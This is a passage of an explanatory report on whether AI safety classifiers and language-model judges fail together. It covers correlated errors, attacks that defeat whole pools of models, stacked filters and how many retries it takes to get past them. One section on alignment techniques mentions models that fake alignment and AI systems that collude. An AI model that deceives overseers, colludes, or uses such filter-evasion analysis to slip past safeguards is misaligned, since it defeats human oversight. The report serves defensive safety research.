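None of these audits measured how many wrong labels passed from one dataset or classifier to the next, and none repeated Kaspersky's test by planting false labels to see who adopted them. Such a test would take longer than Kaspersky's ten days, because a planted label has no effect until somebody trains a new classifier on it. Researchers could test for copying sooner by taking the prompts whose WildGuard labels Ferrao's annotators rejected and giving them to classifiers trained on those labels, such as GLiGuard, and to similar classifiers trained on other data. If the classifiers trained on WildGuard's labels gave the rejected labels much more often than the others did, copying would be the most likely explanation.

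## Do AI models and safety classifiers fail together?

Shared models and labels would matter little if the classifiers built from them still made different mistakes. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes mostly on general-purpose language models, which also serve as judges and as the base of many guard models. They have tested safety classifiers much less often.

### Shared errors among language models

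*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. It used multiple-choice questions because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

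Shared parts do not explain all of this excess. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so unrelated models would also agree more often than random choice predicts. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as making the same mistake.

Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points for models with the same architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 60% agreement for two average models from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Faulty answer keys may contribute to this pattern, because they account for a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models.

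Customers cannot always tell from the names which models are alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy by measuring how far two models agree beyond chance:

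similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option. For two yes-or-no filters with equal error rates, the full measure equals the correlation ρ in the joint miss formula.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the trend.

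Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges favoured models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

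Kim and colleagues found the same bias and traced it to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The same could happen when one language model checks another's safety labels, though neither team tested that.

However, training on another model's labels does not simply copy its errors. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the models that supplied the labels scored 79.2%. The gains were larger where the two models had been less alike. A safety classifier may therefore become more accurate than the model that labels its training data, but it will probably gain less if the two are similar.

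Choosing a second model from another family makes different errors more likely but doesn't guarantee them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports lower error correlation between families on average, but a large overlap once the models were matched for size. It also describes a detector for claims on which two models agree and are both wrong. These shared errors made up 31% to 48% of the tenth of claims that the detector ranked highest, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. Developers could use the detector to decide which agreed verdicts people should check, although it worked less well on some kinds of data it had not been trained on.

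### How many inputs defeat a whole pool of models

Agreement on a fixed set of questions does not show how a group of models would fare against an attacker who searches for inputs that work on many of them. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this, citing *CyberInsecurity* as a precedent:

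systemic adversarial robustness = fewest distinct inputs that together defeat a set share of the models ÷ number of models in the pool

Suppose the pool holds eight models and the attacker wants to defeat all of them. If one input works on every model, the value is 1/8, or 0.125. If each model needs its own input, the value is 1. A low value means the models share weaknesses. For large models, nobody can search every possible input, so the reported values are upper limits on the true ones.

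Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. They made three pools of 20. The classifiers in the first pool differed only in their random starting values, those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third also differed in architecture. The third pool was the most robust, but it was also the most accurate, at 99.2% compared with 98.0% for the first, so part of its robustness may come from better individual classifiers.

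They then trained the 20 most varied classifiers further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Afterwards, an attacker needed markedly fewer inputs to defeat 85% of the pool, although each classifier on its own was about as hard to defeat as before. The classifiers had come to share weaknesses. Because all 20 learned from the same teacher and the same images, either could be the cause.

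For language models, the team used 100 harmful requests and two pools of models. One pool had five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. The team trained the models in each pool on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of distinct inputs needed to defeat every model in the pool.

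| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

(The paper also mentions Claude Opus 4.5. That refers to a separate group of eight published models whose training data is attributed to Opus 4.5. The comparison for that group is weaker, because it used 25 requests for the original models and 22 for their descendants.)

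The decline is large, but shared weaknesses may not account for all of it. The method treats a model that answers the plain harmful request as defeated without any attack, so a model that lost some refusals during the extra training would lower the count even if it shared no weakness with the others. In a third pool, of ten small models, the measure for defeating 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. A control group given the same amount of training by several unrelated teachers would show how much of the change comes from sharing a teacher.

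The two teachers also can't be compared fairly, because training on Claude's outputs always came second. The models tested were chat models, and nobody appears to have applied the measure to a pool of safety classifiers, even though many classifiers learn from other models' labels.

### How safety classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs

The few direct comparisons of safety classifiers show both shared and separate weaknesses. *LongGuard* (2026) sorts 15 guard models into five groups by how they handle long inputs. WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma failed completely, while gpt-oss-safeguard and another model stayed reliable. Llama Guard 4 and a version of Qwen3Guard changed by different amounts on prompts and on responses. Guard models from different developers can fail in the same way, although guard models as a whole are not a monoculture.

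*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models in systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. Adding harmless Wikipedia articles made the guard models more likely to judge the text safe, so they produced fewer false positives but missed more unsafe content. The models still differed in their errors, with OpenAI's gpt-oss models making the fewest on unsafe requests and the most false positives on harmless ones.

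Retraining classifiers on the same data may not make their errors more independent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two causes of shared failure. In the first, the data contains enough information about a case but one training run gets it wrong, so another run may get it right. In the second, the data contains no example of the relevant kind, so every classifier trained on it is likely to fail.

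The chance that a random dataset of n examples contains none of a kind that makes up a share s of all cases is:

(1 − s)^n

If one harmful request in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, a dataset of 1,000 harmful requests has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. With 5,000 requests, the chance falls to about 0.7%. These figures assume random sampling, which is optimistic for safety data because older datasets contain no examples of newer harms.

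### When an update breaks a classifier

A classifier can also fail because a model it depends on changes. To avoid the cost of a separate guard model, some developers train a small classifier on a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text internally. An update to the language model changes these numbers, and a classifier trained on the old ones may stop working.

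Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* with 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained simple classifiers on embeddings from two Qwen models, then artificially shifted the embeddings. ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance.

The classifiers' average confidence nevertheless fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with a stated confidence above 0.8. Someone who monitored only confidence might not notice that the filter had stopped working.

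The experiment does not show how likely such a collapse is, because Sahoo and colleagues did not test a real model update. The shifts they tested were also much larger than they state. Their formula adds random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, so the total length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. That turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees, while the paper gives a figure of about 1 degree.

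ROC-AUC also fell to around 50% when every embedding moved by the same step, which is hard to reconcile with the method. For a classifier of this type, such a move should shift all scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking almost unchanged.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier after every model update and testing it on labelled examples, which is still sound advice. If many customers built classifiers on one hosted model, an update to that model could weaken all of them at once. A staged release like the one CrowdStrike adopted would reveal this only if somebody tested the classifiers on labelled examples at each stage.

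Customers may not know that a model has changed. When Yang tested AI judges, the provider served a different version of one judge than requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field in the response that records the version used.

### Whether a vote between different judges helps

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to combine dissimilar models. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried this by having three small models vote on whether an answer was harmful. They collected answers to 5,000 prompts from each of five chat models and tested all 20 trios from a pool of six judges. They compared these trios with three copies of Llama 3.1 and with Llama Guard 3 alone.

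Each cell shows the share of harmful answers missed, then the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged. The figures for different judges are medians over the 20 trios.

| Model that wrote the answers | Three different judges | Three copies of Llama 3.1 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 56.4%, 3.5% | 50.4%, 5.4% | 68.4%, 6.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 58.6%, 4.7% | 48.6%, 6.4% | 73.3%, 6.4% |
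| phi-4 | 78.4%, 2.9% | 69.4%, 3.2% | 76.8%, 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5%, 10.8% | 62.1%, 4.8% | 64.0%, 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.8%, 12.9% | 63.4%, 4.8% | 86.8%, 0.6% |

The different judges did not beat the three copies on both kinds of error for any of the five chat models. On the two GLM models and phi-4, they wrongly flagged fewer answers but missed more harmful ones. On the two Qwen models, they did the reverse. Changing a single classifier's threshold can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so these results are weak evidence for diversity. The different judges beat Llama Guard 3 on both kinds of error only for the two GLM models.

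The comparison has two further problems. Chen and colleagues copied only one of the six judges, Llama 3.1, so a difference between the trios may reflect how well that model judges rather than the effect of copying it. They also treated a large Qwen model's verdicts as correct. Half of the 20 trios included a smaller Qwen model, which may have scored higher because it shared the large one's mistakes. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of the verdicts with another AI model, which agreed on 99. But the large Qwen model had judged only nine of the 100 answers harmful, so the check gives little evidence of how well it recognises harm.

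Using different judges did help in one case. All three copies of Llama 3.1 passed a story about humiliating a boy, but two of three different judges flagged it, as did the large Qwen model. Answers with more votes against them were also more often harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend HeteroGuard for deciding which answers need closer review, not as a complete safeguard.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

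Besides filters, developers use alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave as intended. These techniques may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Their table records their judgments based on the literature rather than experimental results.

The techniques range from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings, to proposals that nobody has yet used on a leading model. The conditions include sudden jumps in AI capabilities, models that pretend to be aligned, AI systems that collude, and dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training but not in new situations.

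Dung and Mai found that the cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Training on AI feedback has the same six weaknesses as training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and training on human feedback has all of these except collusion. A company that used all three techniques would have little protection against conditions that defeat any one of them.

They think debate and representation engineering make a better combination. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns linked to unwanted behaviour. The two techniques have largely different weaknesses, but both could fail through dangerous generalisation. The same is true of every other technique in the table except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its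 own.

The table is useful for choosing what to test but cannot give a probability of joint failure. Two techniques may both be exposed to deception but might fail at very different rates. Some entries are also uncertain. For example, iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, may be open to deception and collusion according to the text, but the table lists it as exposed to neither.

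### Where the comparison with computer security holds

The main difference between a computer worm and an input that gets past an AI filter is that the input does not normally spread by itself. A service that gives a harmful answer does not go on to attack other services. The exception would be text that makes an AI agent pass it on to other agents. People can still post a successful prompt online for others to copy, which is slower than a worm but can reach just as many services.

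Repairs can also be faster with a hosted filter, because its operator can change it for all customers at once, including those who would never have installed a patch. The developer of a downloaded guard model can't do this.

Fixing a classifier is also less certain to work than patching a program. A programmer can often remove a specific flaw completely, but retraining a classifier to catch one harmful prompt may leave it open to a reworded version or create new false positives.

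Keeping a hosted model's weights secret also protects it, because an attacker has to test it by sending requests, which the operator can record and limit. Secrecy protects less if the hosted filter is a modified version of a public model, because an attacker can search for inputs that get past the public model and try the most promising ones on the hosted filter.

The central point of the 2003 argument about software monoculture also applies to shared classifiers. If many services use the same classifier with the same settings, an input that gets past it on one service will usually get past it on all of them. An attacker has to find that input only once, just as a malware author has to develop an exploit only once. Different thresholds or policies help only if they change the verdict on that input.

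An input that gets past one filter can still fail if the service has other defences, because the language model may refuse or a second filter may catch the answer. How much diversity helps therefore depends on where the defences differ.

### Diversity between providers and within one stack

Someone who wants a harmful answer needs only one provider to give it, so differences between providers' filters give an attacker more chances. But within one provider's stack, a request has to get past every filter that can block it, so using different filters there makes the attack harder.

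Suppose four providers each use a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests, and that different filters make independent errors. An attacker sends the same request to all four.

| Filters at each provider | Chance of getting past at least one provider | Chance of getting past all four |
|---|---|---|
| The same filter everywhere | 5% | 5% |
| One filter of its own | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| The same filter everywhere, plus one of its own | 0.9% | 0.00003% |

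The 18.5% comes from the "at least one falls" formula. Four different filters are worse than one shared filter against an attacker who needs only one answer, but better against a failure that would do serious harm only if it hit all the providers at once, such as a faulty update to the shared filter.

Combining a shared filter with a separate one at each provider works well against both dangers. If each provider instead used two filters of its own, an attacker's chance of getting past at least one provider would be about 1.0%, slightly higher than with the shared filter. Sharing one filter therefore has little downside in this example, provided that every provider adds another whose errors are independent. If the shared filter failed completely, the attacker's chance would return to 18.5%.

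(These figures assume that the providers are equally strict. An open-weight model that the attacker can run without a filter would make the other providers' defences irrelevant, if it is capable enough for the task.)

Using different filters also helps users with harmless requests, because someone wrongly blocked by one provider can try another. If all providers use the same filter, that user cannot get an answer anywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors.

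A developer who stacks filters has to decide how many of them must flag a request before the system blocks it. The table assumes that each filter misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. The last two columns show the results for a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Number missed | Number wrongly blocked |
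|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
| Two filters, either can block | 0.25% | 1.99% | 2.5 | about 19,900 |
| Three filters, at least two must object | about 0.7% | 0.03% | about 7 | about 300 |

A majority of three misses a harmful request when at least two filters miss it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The same calculation with 1% gives a false alarm rate of about 0.03%. The vote lets through about five more harmful requests per million than the two-filter rule, but it blocks almost 20,000 fewer harmless ones per million. The better choice depends on the harm. A developer worried about help with biological weapons might accept the two-filter rule's extra false alarms, while one who filters rude comments probably would not.

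Correlation removes much of this advantage. In a simple model, the filters give one common verdict on a share ρ of all items and decide independently on the rest, so every pair of filters has correlation ρ. Yang's two judges had a ρ of about 0.43 for misses. The table uses the same value for false alarms, which is an assumption because Yang's figure covers only misses.

| Correlation ρ | Either of two: missed | Either of two: wrongly blocked | Majority of three: missed | Majority of three: wrongly blocked |
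|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.99% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| 0.43 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

At ρ = 0.43, the two-filter rule has a little under half as many misses as a single filter, whereas with independent filters it would have a twentieth as many. Correlation increases the vote's false alarms even more. The vote would reduce them by a factor of more than 30 if the filters were independent, but at ρ = 0.43 it reduces them by a factor of only about two. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes them about four times as common as they would be with independent filters.

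A developer should therefore choose a second filter by what it catches that the first misses, not by its accuracy alone. Yang found that adding rules for cloud services to a set of text-matching rules cut the set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But a panel of AI judges already caught every extra action the new rules blocked, so the combined system caught no more than before. A crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of harmful actions caught a few that the judges had missed.

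To compare whole stacks, Yang converts the joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

This gives about 1.3 layers for the two AI judges, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would. The text-matching rules combined with one judge give about 2.1 layers. These values depend on the test set. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions from areas they did not target, and their advantage in independence was smaller there.

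Filters of different kinds can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Littlewood and Miller showing that deliberately different methods can have negatively correlated failures, so that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

These rates all describe a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If each new version of a request had an independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need an average of about 20 attempts to get past one filter and 400 to get past two that fail independently. If the two filters' failures were correlated at ρ = 0.43, the average would fall to about 44. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated blocked requests might stop an attacker who needs 400 attempts, but it would have much less time to notice one who needs 44.
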